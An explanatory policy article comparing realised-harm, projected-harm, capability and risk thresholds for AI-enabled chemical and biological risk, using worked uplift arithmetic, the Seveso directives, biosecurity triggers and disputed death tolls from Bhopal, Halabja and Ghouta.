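# Harm thresholds and capability thresholds for catastrophic chemical and biological risk

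## What a chemical or biological risk tier is

A risk tier is a named level of danger with a stated set of safeguards that apply once an AI system reaches it. Advanced AI systems can explain methods in chemistry and biology, summarise research and suggest why an experiment failed. The same help could serve someone who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon, so the companies that develop these systems, and some of the legislatures that regulate them, sort the danger into risk tiers.

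A risk tier links a level of danger to what the developer must do about it. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, divides most of these duties into security and deployment measures. Security measures guard against theft, especially of a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model outside its developer's control. Deployment measures limit what users can get from the system. The developer can train it to refuse certain requests, filter its answers, or open some functions only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. If no safeguard reduces the danger enough, the developer must hold the system back. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which AI developers can sign to show that they comply with EU law, commits them to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall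 a model where necessary.

Developers are supposed to settle all this before they know how a particular system will turn out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these arrangements "if-then commitments", meaning that if a system has a given capability, the developer takes a given action. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out a reason to commit early, which is that a company that has just finished an expensive model has a strong incentive to find its risks acceptable.

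Thresholds separate tiers, so two thresholds make three tiers. Koessler and colleagues give an example from the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between these, operators must reduce the risk as far as they reasonably can.

Few boundaries in AI are as clear as that, and people who write about AI tiers disagree about what a tier should measure. Caputo and colleagues define tiers by expected harm. The EU code requires signatories to define them by what a model can do, though they may add estimates of risk. It also requires the tiers to be measurable and at least one to be above the model's current level.

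### One system under four thresholds

An invented case helps to separate the possibilities. A developer has built a general-purpose AI assistant. Analysts estimate that 1 in 100 people with a basic scientific education who seriously attempt a biological attack would succeed using only the internet and textbooks, and that 3 in 100 would succeed if they also used the assistant. They expect one serious attempt every ten years and about 2,000 deaths if an attempt succeeds. Nobody has yet used the assistant in an attack. Real analysts would be very uncertain about each of these numbers.

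| Kind of threshold | Trigger for the upper tier | Has the assistant reached it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Realised harm | Someone has used the assistant in an attack that killed at least 1,000 people | No |
| Projected harm | The assistant could plausibly contribute to an attack that kills at least 1,000 people | Yes |
| Capability | The assistant at least doubles the chance of success of a person with a basic scientific education, compared with the internet and textbooks | Yes, it triples it |
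| Risk | The assistant raises the yearly probability of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people by more than 0.5 percentage points | No, it adds 0.2 points |

A system meets a **realised-harm threshold** only when deaths, injuries or damage have occurred. Few writers on AI propose such a threshold outright. Caputo and colleagues come close. As a fallback for dangers that are hard to measure, they suggest choosing representative disaster scenarios and defining the lower tiers by the partial occurrence of the harms and the top tier by the full disaster.

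A **projected-harm threshold** states how much harm a system could plausibly cause or contribute to, before any has occurred. The most similar concept in the literature is the "outcome-based" threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an association of AI developers, describes this as a list of intolerable outcomes and scenarios in which someone misuses an AI system to cause them.

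A **capability threshold** states what a system can do, or can help a given kind of person do. Whoever chose the trigger in the table presumably had deaths in mind, but it doesn't specify a number, so a tester can check whether a system meets it without estimating deaths.

A **risk threshold** limits the combination of likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries routinely use such limits. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, according to Koessler and colleagues.

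So the assistant belongs in the upper tier under two of the triggers but not under the other two, even though the analysts agree on all the facts. Different numbers in the triggers would change this pattern. Regulators also use a compute threshold, which is based on the number of calculations used to train a model. Koessler and colleagues recommend it only as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely, because the amount of computation is a poor guide to danger.

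### Severity, likelihood and capability

Severity is how bad the harm would be, in deaths, injuries or damage. Likelihood is how probable the harm is over a stated period. Safety engineers combine the two when they define risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which refers to the probability and severity of harm. A capability, by contrast, is something a system can do, whether or not anyone asks it to.

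A formula from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, shows how they fit together. For each route to an attack,

expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from a success. To find what AI adds, they calculate the figure with and without AI and subtract.

For the invented assistant, N is 0.1 and h is 2,000 deaths. Without the assistant, P is 0.01, which gives 0.001 successful attacks and 2 expected deaths per year. With it, P is 0.03, which gives 0.003 successful attacks and 6 expected deaths per year. The assistant therefore adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly probability of an attack and 4 expected deaths per year, while the projected harm of a single attack remains 2,000 deaths. Both 4 and 2,000 describe the same danger, so a tier defined by "harm"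 could be read as setting very different thresholds unless it specifies which measure it uses.

If a violent group forms and serious attempts rise to one every two years, the same assistant adds 1 percentage point to the yearly probability and crosses the risk threshold. A capability test would give the same result as before, because the assistant hasn't changed. This is why Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on the number of malicious people, their skill, their willingness to use the system and how prepared society is. Ziosi and colleagues similarly object that capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm.

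The mismatch already occurs in the tiers that developers have published for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues compared these tiers and found two that describe roughly the same harm, but one depends on what the model can do and the other on how much expected harm it adds. A model can therefore reach the first tier without reaching the second.

A system's capabilities can also change any term of the formula. A system that helps beginners do something experts already know how to do may increase the number of attempts and the share that succeed. One that helps experts make something more harmful than anything known increases h.

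The phrase "harm-based threshold" obscures most of these distinctions. One reader takes it to mean harm that has occurred and waits for a death toll before acting. Another takes it to mean harm that somebody foresees, and acts on an assessment. A third may take it to mean expected harm, the probability-weighted average of possible harms, which makes it a kind of risk threshold. The verb usually shows which meaning is intended, since "has caused 1,000 deaths" requires the deaths to have occurred, while "could cause 1,000 deaths" requires only that they be possible.

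Past disasters add to the confusion. A tier-setter may use a past event, called a reference disaster, to show how severe a tier's harm must be. The phrase "an attack as deadly as that one" sets the severity, but it doesn't mean that safeguards wait until such an attack has happened. A tier-setter who wants them earlier has to write that down.

### Why contagion matters for severity

A chemical release can harm many people, including rescuers exposed to contaminated survivors, but the substance does not multiply. The amount released and the number of people in its path limit the harm.

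A contagious agent multiplies in the people it infects, and they can pass it on to others who were nowhere near the release. The reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects. Suppose a release infects 10 people. If the reproduction number is 0.8, each round of infection is smaller than the last, and the outbreak dies out after about 50 cases (10 divided by 0.2). If it stays at 2, the tenth round alone brings 10 × 2¹⁰, or 10,240, new cases. In reality the number falls as people become immune, change their behaviour or receive vaccines, but the final death toll still depends largely on what happens after the release. An analyst who knows everything about the release itself may therefore be wrong about the number of deaths by a factor of a thousand.

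In severity, the release of some biological agents resembles a chemical release. Some disease-causing organisms rarely or never pass from person to person, and toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, do not reproduce. Anterola and colleagues note that scenarios of biological risk usually focus on mass casualties from infectious agents. Someone who starts from that framing can easily give "chemical and biological" risk a single severity figure that fits only contagious agents.

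Most deaths from an acute chemical release occur soon after it, although some survivors fall ill years later. An epidemic may take many months to cause a given number of deaths, so a realised-harm threshold set at that number could remain unmet long after it is clear that the outbreak will reach it.

### Uplift and its baseline

The capability trigger in the table compares a person who has the assistant with the same kind of person who does not. The difference is called uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's chance of success over a stated baseline without it. Researchers estimate it in uplift studies, where some participants attempt a task with AI and others without. For chemical and biological risks, the baseline is typically what people can find by searching the internet, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

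Even with good data, uplift can be measured in more than one way. The invented assistant raises the chance of success by only 2 percentage points, but that triples it. Uplift also depends on the user, since an expert may gain nothing from advice that greatly improves a beginner's chances. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) includes the criticism that industry thresholds often leave unclear whether they concern the model's raw ability or its ability in the hands of a particular user.

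The choice of baseline causes the most trouble. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers variously compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. Suppose the assistant is the last of four models, and the chance of success was 1% with no AI, then 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3% as each model appeared. All four would pass a rule that lets each model add half a point to its predecessor's figure, and the chance of success would triple without any single release looking alarming. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns against using existing models as the baseline in this way.

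One remedy is to fix the baseline at the resources available in a certain year. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) says this keeps the baseline from shifting, but may prove too inflexible as the world changes. Eventually, a fixed baseline credits a new system with help that anyone could have found elsewhere. It is still useful for measuring how much danger has built up since that year, while a current baseline measures how much of that danger a developer could remove by withholding this particular system. An uplift figure therefore means little unless its author states which baseline it uses.

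A person who sets a tier must first choose its trigger. They then choose the past disasters that will determine its severity, decide which figures to take from them, and compare those figures with the ones already in law. Next, they must describe the capability, check that the description and the harm figure refer to the same danger, and pick the evaluations that will count as evidence. Finally, they decide whether a system has reached the tier, usually on incomplete evidence, and when to revise the tier.

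## Choosing what should trigger a tier

The main argument for a realised-harm threshold is that casualties are hard to dispute, whereas a developer and its critics can argue for months over whether a test shows that a model is dangerous. The threshold also spares users from refused questions and identity checks if a model looks alarming in tests but nobody ever misuses it.

### Waiting for harm

Waiting for harm before triggering a tier works best where small harms come before large ones, and cyberattacks may be such a case. Caputo and colleagues expect attackers to use AI against easy weaknesses in poorly defended systems before they manage harder ones, and existing reporting systems would pick up many of these attacks. They call such attacks "practical evaluations" of the technology. Whoever sets the tiers could learn from these attacks while accepting fairly minor damage.

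Biological attacks provide much less information of this kind. Anterola and colleagues put the rate of successful, sophisticated attacks in the modern era at effectively zero, and the few known cases differ widely in attacker, agent and method. The first success could therefore be the catastrophe that the tier is meant to prevent. Failed attempts might give some warning, but attackers have good reason to conceal them.

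The absence of attacks so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological-weapons project or released a pathogen. But if the true probability of an AI-assisted attack were 1% per year, the chance of ten years without one would still be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, compared with 100% if there were no risk. After ten years without an attack, a developer using a realised-harm threshold would do the same thing whether the annual risk was 1% or zero.

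After an attack, investigators still have to connect it to a particular system. Koessler and colleagues suggest borrowing the "but-for" test from law, under which a model counts as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. To apply the test, investigators need the attacker's records and an estimate of what the attacker could have done with a search engine. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes research from the University of Cambridge on Boko Haram militants who used AI tools from five companies, in some cases to design explosive devices. If a group like that carried out a chemical attack, it would be unclear which company's model should move up a tier. Users also conceal identifying information. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* mentions five cases, disclosed by the AI developer Anthropic, of people who hid their countries while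 asking for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. With a contagious agent, investigators might first have to establish that the outbreak was deliberate.

By then the safeguards may be useless. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can copy the model, retrain it and remove its protections. The developer can't recall the downloaded weights. Anterola and colleagues therefore count open weights as more exposure in their risk model than public access through the developer's own servers, where the developer can still close accounts.

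Even safeguards that remain possible may take too long to build. RAND (2026), a research organisation, warns that some defences against AI-enabled biological attacks need years of building and testing, so waiting until the danger is undeniable would leave a period without them. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that he anticipates "potentially" a societal-scale bioweapon incident within a year. This is one person's forecast, but if he is right, defences that take years to build would arrive years too late if work on them began only after the incident.

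These objections are most serious for the risks that tiers usually cover. The Frontier Model Forum reported in June 2025 that developers' safety frameworks typically focus on severe and irreversible risks.

### Estimating the risk directly

If waiting is too dangerous, the most natural alternative is to set a limit on the risk itself. Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they directly concern how likely people are to be hurt and how badly, which is what society cares about. A company that measures both cyber and biological risk in expected deaths can also compare them and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most deaths, whereas two capability thresholds may permit very different amounts of risk without anyone noticing. A regulator who sets a risk threshold can also leave the choice of safeguards to the company,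 which then has a reason to find cheaper ones.

Risk is hard to estimate because there are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence on who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues also admit that a risk threshold gives a company an incentive to produce a low estimate, because it can no longer decide afterwards that a high risk is acceptable. They suggest having separate assessors estimate the stages of an attack, so that no single person's optimism determines the total.

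That would help with bias but wouldn't make up for missing knowledge. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a minimum threshold for biological risk from expected harm and concluded that they couldn't yet defend a number. Analysts of cyber risk can use incident data to correct a wrong estimate of how often attacks happen. Analysts of biological risk have never observed a full sophisticated attack of the relevant kind, so their estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm are expert judgements that they can't check against outcomes.

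Even with perfect estimates, someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The limit also depends on how many kinds of risk it covers. American regulators once capped the risk from a rocket launch at 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced those caps with a single cap of 100 in a million for all three. A tier for contagious agents alone should likewise have a stricter limit than one for all chemical and biological attacks.

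AI companies have mostly avoided stating such limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates companies on whether they express their risk tolerance as a numerical severity multiplied by a numerical probability. OpenAI's framework scored 0% on this criterion. It describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but attaches no probability to any specific risk.

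A projected-harm threshold avoids the problem by leaving out likelihood. The Frontier Model Forum considers such outcome-based thresholds a promising compromise, partly because the scenarios stay useful as the technology changes. But a threshold based on what "could contribute" to a disaster would cover almost anything, including a chemistry textbook. The Forum describes a narrower version, which applies only if a model could "uniquely enable" the scenario. Read strictly, that would exempt two equally dangerous models, since neither is unique. Koessler and colleagues also point out that a company that looks only at what is possible may set thresholds that are too restrictive, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

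They propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which maps the steps from a capability to the harm, and uses it to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Testers look for that capability from then on.

For example, the risk threshold for the invented assistant in the previous section allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of added yearly probability. With one serious attempt every ten years, a system reaches that limit when it raises an attacker's chance of success by 5 points, from 1% to 6%, so the capability threshold should be a sixfold improvement. With one attempt every two years, the system reaches the limit at 1 point, from 1% to 2%, so the capability threshold should be a doubling. The trigger in the earlier table was a doubling, so whoever chose it either expected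 more than one attempt every ten years or accepted less risk.

Koessler and colleagues want such calculations to inform the choice without settling it. A company might keep a capability threshold that seems too lax if it has good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability is very beneficial. This is sensible because the estimates are weak, but it gives companies back some of the discretion that a risk threshold was supposed to remove.

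### Testing for capability

A large practical advantage of capability thresholds is that a developer can test for them before releasing a model, without waiting for anyone to be hurt or guessing how many terrorists there are. The Frontier Model Forum found that they are the most common type of threshold in safety frameworks. It calls them an effective compromise, more closely tied to the danger than the amount of computation used in training and easier to measure than risk. It says the data for risk thresholds are missing, but that these thresholds could provide a more direct basis for decisions once robust methods exist.

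The Forum's preference for capability thresholds is convenient for the companies it represents, which would otherwise have to say publicly how many expected deaths they accept. The preference could still be right, since Koessler and colleagues, who work at a research institute, also recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

Capability is still only a proxy for risk. The *War on the Rocks* commentary, by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, argues that AI tools already outperform experts at some biological design tasks, but that nobody can use them to make a virus without access to essential supplies. A test of design ability alone would exaggerate the danger while suppliers control that access, and would not detect the increase if those controls failed. The same capability may also call for different safeguards, depending on who is likely to use it. RAND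 suggests that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual, while a state programme is more likely to respond to higher costs or a greater chance of being caught.

Caputo and colleagues note that AI abilities can be "jagged", meaning strong at some tasks and weak at others that seem similar, so a capability test may miss the task that matters. A test result is also only a lower bound on what the model can do, because a more skilled user may get more out of it than the testers did. The memo therefore recommends safety buffers, so that a system close to a threshold counts as having reached it. The buffer should be larger where measurement is worse or the tier is higher.

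The experts at the Oxford meeting ranked the options in almost the opposite order to the Forum. In their memo, they recommend basing tiers on numerical estimates of likelihood and severity wherever possible, on scenarios where the nature of the risk rules out such estimates, and on capabilities only where scenarios won't work either. They also write that governments and public deliberation should determine how much risk society accepts.

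In practice the two positions are closer than this suggests. The memo expects capability evaluations to remain the baseline, and its best example for numerical tiers is cybersecurity, where data are plentiful. Biological dangers are easy to express in deaths, but their probabilities are very hard to estimate. For a biological tier, the disagreement is mainly about whether a company should have to publish the rough risk estimate behind its capability threshold. It probably should, since otherwise outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is set at the right level.

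### When acting early pays

A simple rule makes the choice between acting now and waiting more concrete. Safeguards are worth having before any harm occurs when

p × D × a > C

where p is the yearly probability of the event, D is the number of deaths it would cause, a is the share of those expected deaths that the safeguards would avert, and C is the yearly cost of the safeguards. If p is 0.1%, D is one million and a is one half, the left side comes to 500 expected deaths averted per year.

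Comparing this with a cost in money requires a dollar value for preventing a death. Anterola and colleagues keep their biological estimates in casualties because any conversion adds another number that people could dispute. The table below uses $10 million only as an illustration.

| Situation | Yearly probability | Deaths | Share averted | Expected deaths averted per year | Highest yearly cost worth paying |
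| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 50% | 500 | $5 billion |
| Much rarer event | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.5 | $5 million |
| Much smaller event | 0.1% | 1,000 | 50% | 0.5 | $5 million |
| Safeguards that barely work | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1 | $10 million |
| Frequent small accidents | 50% | 20 | 50% | 5 | $50 million |

If the safeguards cost $100 million per year, only the starting case justifies them. Waiting is defensible in the other cases, and is most attractive when accidents are small and frequent, because the first one will probably come within a year or two and may show which safeguards work.

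Uncertainty about the probability is a weaker reason to wait than it seems. Suppose a tier-setter thinks there is a 90% chance that the event's yearly probability is 1 in a million, as in the second row, and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000, as in the starting case. The weighted average is still about 50 expected deaths averted per year, worth $500 million, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance of the higher probability.

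The same arithmetic is easy to abuse, because anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can use it to justify almost any safeguard. A probability of 1 in a million and a toll of one billion also give 500 expected deaths averted. When neither number has evidence behind it, the rule mostly shows what a person would have to believe to act.

The downsides of safeguards are also uncertain, and they include more than the developer's expenses. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told The Irish Times that the information used to create a bioweapon is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine. If restrictions delayed medicines that would have saved 600 lives a year, they would do more harm than good even in the starting case. Caputo and colleagues agree that benefits matter, but find them so hard to measure that they would concentrate on harm for now. Leaving out benefits understates the downsides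 of safeguards.

The rule also covers only one year at a time, which understates the case for acting early when a decision is hard to reverse. If a developer publishes weights that people use for ten years, the starting case implies 5,000 expected deaths that safeguards could have averted. If safeguards take three years to build, a government that waits for the first attack leaves people unprotected for another three years, which adds 1,500 expected deaths to those from the attack itself.

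### Industrial safety law after Seveso

European law on chemical plants developed in response to realised harm. Wettig and Porter (1999), in *The Seveso II Directive*, trace it to two accidents. In 1974 an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people, and in 1976 a plant at Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin that contaminated about ten square miles. The European Community adopted the first Seveso directive in 1982, after almost three years of negotiation. It amended the directive in 1987 and 1988, following the gas leak at Bhopal in India and a warehouse fire near Basel that polluted the Rhine, and replaced it in 1996. According to Engineers Ireland's *What does the Seveso III Directive mean for operating companies*, the law was extended again in 2003 after more accidents, including an explosion at a fertiliser plant in Toulouse.

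Disasters prompted the Seveso rules, but Seveso II sets a site's tier by the quantity of dangerous substances present, so its duties apply before an accident happens. For chlorine, the lower tier starts at 10 tonnes and the upper tier at 25. The operator of an upper-tier site must send the authorities a safety report, and every operator must be able to prove at any time that it has taken all necessary measures. Quantity is an imperfect proxy for danger, as capability is, but an inspector can check it before an accident. The first Seveso directive applied to individual installations, so a company could escape its duties by splitting its stock into smaller units. Seveso II closed this loophole by counting the whole site.

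Realised harm instead triggers reporting and revision in this system. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III, requires member states to notify the European Commission of major accidents, and one death or six hospitalised workers is enough to qualify. Member states should also report near misses that offer technical lessons. Every four years the Commission must report on accidents and what they may mean for the law, according to Parltrack's *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances*.

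The reports were useful because there were many of them. Wettig and Porter count about 130 major accidents in the decade after the first directive, and management failures had contributed to over 90% of accidents since 1982. The second directive, Seveso II, therefore required upper-tier operators to set up safety management systems. An official review that Parltrack summarises concluded that Seveso II had helped keep major accidents infrequent for such an industrialised region.

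Several conditions made learning this way tolerable. Most accidents were small compared with what a society can absorb, and they happened often enough to reveal a pattern. Investigators knew which plant had failed and who ran it. Authorities could inspect similar plants or shut them down, and the technology changed slowly enough that a law adopted six years after Seveso still addressed the right danger. No one was trying to cause the accidents, so publishing what went wrong did not help an enemy plan the next one.

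"Tolerable" needs a qualification, though. Bhopal killed more than 2,500 people, and Europe improved its law partly from a disaster that other people suffered.

An AI-assisted release of a contagious agent would meet hardly any of these conditions. The toll might have no practical limit, there would be few earlier cases, and the source could be hard to find. A chemical attack comes closer to meeting them because the amount released limits the harm, but it would still be deliberate, and the attacker might be using model weights that nobody can recall. The Seveso system's division of labour is the part that transfers best. A tier-setter can use capability to trigger safeguards, and incidents and near misses to trigger a review of whether the threshold is in the right place.

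### Triggers agreed in advance

Whatever a tier measures, people have to recognise when a system has reached it, often from limited information. Raj Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, describes how an agreed trigger helped in 2023. H5N1 influenza had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. If a pandemic was starting, the government would need to commit billions of dollars within days. Panjabi advised waiting because his team had already agreed to look for sustained transmission between people. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years and found no unusual rise in cases.

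His trigger was an observable event that would come before most of the deaths, rather than a death toll or a property of the virus in a laboratory. That makes it an attractive compromise between realised harm and capability, provided that such an event exists and somebody can see it.

Panjabi thinks AI policy lacks this kind of preparation. The White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in 2026, leaves them largely free to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. Bill Gates has warned that AI crossed a threshold for bio-attack capability this year. Panjabi agrees that it crossed a line, but says nothing followed because nobody had decided beforehand what crossing it should trigger.

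He proposes three triggers of his own and pairs each with an action:

| What Panjabi is watching for | What he says it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Someone without advanced biological expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need expert judgement | Independent evaluators who test models before deployment |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA synthesis company, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing tools for biological design systems |
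| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening by synthesis companies, remote-controlled laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesis machines |

All three concern the step from knowledge to physical work, which Panjabi regards as the main remaining barrier, so they are closer to harm than a test of whether a model answers dangerous questions. The first and third are capability thresholds because they describe help to a certain kind of person. The second is an event like the one his team watched for in 2023.

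However, most of the actions have to be in place before the triggers can work. Without independent testing, nobody may learn that a beginner has solved an expert's problem, and without tracing tools, a synthesis company may not know that AI generated a sequence. In 2023 the emergency rooms were already collecting the data, but much of the equipment needed for AI and biology doesn't exist yet, and a Senate bill to expand screening has not moved since January, according to Panjabi. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, on which he serves, has also called for investment in model evaluation and synthesis screening, in the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*.

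The wording would also need to be more precise. Epidemiologists know how to look for "sustained human-to-human transmission", but "substantially reduced" experience could mean a week less training or several years less. Two evaluators could look at the same study and disagree about whether the trigger had been met, at a point when that was supposed to be settled.

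## What past disasters did and did not show

Anyone who defines a harm threshold as "as deadly as Bhopal" needs to know how many people Bhopal killed. Deaths from chemical and biological disasters are hard to count, partly because there is usually no record of who was present, like the passenger list after a plane crash. People flee the area, whole families die together, some survivors fall ill years later, and governments may have reasons to prefer a higher or lower death toll.

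The table sets out several events that could serve as reference disasters.

| Event | Cause | Deaths and injuries | Basis of the death figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bhopal, India, 1984 | Industrial accident, though the company blamed sabotage | About 3,800 killed at once, and between 5,295 and 30,000 in total; over 500,000 injured | Compensation awards and estimates of later deaths |
| Halabja, Iraq, 1988 | Attack by Iraqi forces | 3,200 to 7,000 killed; 7,000 to 10,000 injured | Names from survivors; Kurdish and Iranian estimates |
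| Tokyo subway, 1995 | Attack by the cult Aum Shinrikyo | 13 or 14 killed; thousands injured, about 50 of them severely | Individual deaths |
| Ghouta, Syria, 2013 | Attack, almost certainly by Syrian government forces, which denied it | 355 killed at three hospitals, or 1,429 in total; about 3,600 patients at those hospitals | Hospital reports; a U.S. government assessment |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Attack | 5 killed | Individual deaths |
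| Smallpox among the Aztecs, 1519–1520 | Natural spread after Europeans arrived | 5 to 8 million killed | Historical estimates |
| 1918 influenza | Natural | Millions killed | Statistical estimates |
| COVID-19 | Disputed | Millions killed | Confirmed deaths or excess deaths, which differ greatly |

### Bhopal's many death tolls

On the night of 2 December 1984, toxic gas began to leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal owned by the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Broughton (2005), in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, estimates that 3,800 people died immediately. He also cites estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades.

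Those figures are compatible because they cover different periods. The official figures are harder to reconcile. According to the Supreme Court of India's *Union of India & Ors. versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023), the government's figure in 1988 was 2,660 deaths, close to the "more than 2,500" in Wettig and Porter's history of the Seveso rules. When the government and the company settled in 1989, the court used a figure of about 3,000. By 2010 the government was claiming 5,295.

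In between, the number had been much higher. The Government of India's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2003), an answer to a question in parliament, lists 22,149 claims for deaths and 15,190 awards. Eight years later, the Government of India's *Compensation to Bhopal Gas Tragedy Victims* (2011) lists only 5,295 awards for deaths. The minister gave no reason for the change. Death awards fell by about 9,900 and injury awards rose by about 14,600, while the total hardly changed, so officials may have reclassified roughly 10,000 deaths as injuries, perhaps because they accepted that the gas had harmed these people but not that it had killed them.

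Compensation awards can also miss deaths. Survivors' campaigners point out in *Basic Facts & Figures, Numbers of Dead and Injured, Bhopal Disaster* that in some families nobody was left to claim. Hundreds of thousands of people fled the city that night, and Broughton notes that researchers lost track of many who never returned. The highest figure, up to 30,000 deaths, appears in *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure*, a study of children born to women who survived the disaster.

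The injury figures have a different problem. In 1989 the Supreme Court had to approve a settlement before anyone had examined most of the claims, so it relied on rough estimates. They turned out to be wrong in both directions:

| Category | Court's estimate in 1989 | Awards by 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | 3,000 | 5,295 |
| Injuries of "utmost severity" | 2,000 | 42 |
| Permanent disability | 30,000 | 4,902 |
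| Temporary disability | 20,000 | 35,455 |
| Minor injuries | 50,000 | 527,894 |

Minor injuries make up over 90% of the injury awards. A tier that counts "deaths or injuries" would therefore put Bhopal at about 574,000 casualties with minor injuries or about 46,000 without them. Some of the harm also had not yet appeared in 1989. The court later told the government to insure at least 100,000 people without symptoms who might develop them, including children not yet born, but the government never bought the insurance.

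Nobody has a good figure for the economic damage from Bhopal. The Indian government sued for about $3.3 billion and settled for $470 million. Broughton argues that Union Carbide would have owed more than $10 billion if it had paid at the rate American courts were awarding to asbestosis victims. In 2022 the government put its own spending on relief and rehabilitation at about 50 billion rupees and environmental damage at about 5 billion, but the court refused to reopen the settlement. These figures are all legal claims or payments, and none covers everything the city lost. They still provide a rough check on tiers that can be met by either deaths or financial damage. Bhopal easily counts as severe harm under OpenAI's framework because of its deaths and injuries, but even Broughton's $10 billion is far below the framework's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

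Bhopal's toll also depended on conditions at the plant and in the city. Broughton describes a plant that was losing money and ran with several safety systems switched off or out of order, at standards far below those of its sister plant in West Virginia. Most of the people who died immediately lived in a poor settlement next to the plant. The city had four major hospitals but no emergency plan for mass casualties, and doctors didn't know exactly which gas they were dealing with. The same leak at a better-run plant in a better-prepared city would probably have killed far fewer people, so a severity tier based on Bhopal's toll assumes similar conditions.

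### Counting the dead in a war

Halabja was a Kurdish town in Iraq, a few miles from the Iranian border. Refugees from the Iran-Iraq War had raised its population to 60,000 or more. On 16 March 1988, after Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had entered the town, Iraqi forces struck it with conventional weapons in the morning and gas in the afternoon.

Most published death tolls run from 4,000 to 7,000. Human Rights Watch's *First Anfal* traces them to Kurdish and Iranian estimates, which need some caution because both groups were at war with Iraq. Shorsh Resool, a Kurdish researcher, systematically interviewed survivors and compiled a list of 3,200 people who had died. Human Rights Watch concludes that the true number was certainly higher. The Kurdistan Regional Government now puts the toll at 3,200 to 5,000 killed and 7,000 to 10,000 injured.

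A list of names is good evidence for a minimum death toll, but a living person has to supply each name, so it has the same weakness as the claims in Bhopal. It may also include people who died from the conventional bombing or during the freezing journey to Iran, when many children died. Counting only the deaths from gas would require separating these causes years after the event.

Halabja is also an extreme case. Human Rights Watch reports that Iraqi forces used chemical weapons against dozens of Kurdish villages that year, and calls Halabja the greatest single atrocity of the war against the Kurds. About six days after Halabja, Iraqi forces attacked a temporary camp full of fighters and fleeing families. A local commander believed the gas had killed as many as 28 people there and injured about 300. The average severity across all the attacks would be much lower than Halabja's. Using Halabja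 as the benchmark may be acceptable for a tier meant to describe the worst plausible outcome, but it would be misleading in an estimate of expected harm.

On 21 August 2013, rockets hit two opposition-held districts 16 kilometres apart in Ghouta, outside Damascus. United Nations investigators (2013) found that chemical weapons had been used on a relatively large scale, and The Moscow Times (2013) reports that they confirmed the use of sarin, a nerve agent. The United States, Britain and France held the Syrian government responsible, while Syria and Russia blamed the rebels. Human Rights Watch's *Attacks on Ghouta* (2013) found the claim that rebels were responsible inconsistent with the evidence and concluded that government forces were "almost certainly" responsible.

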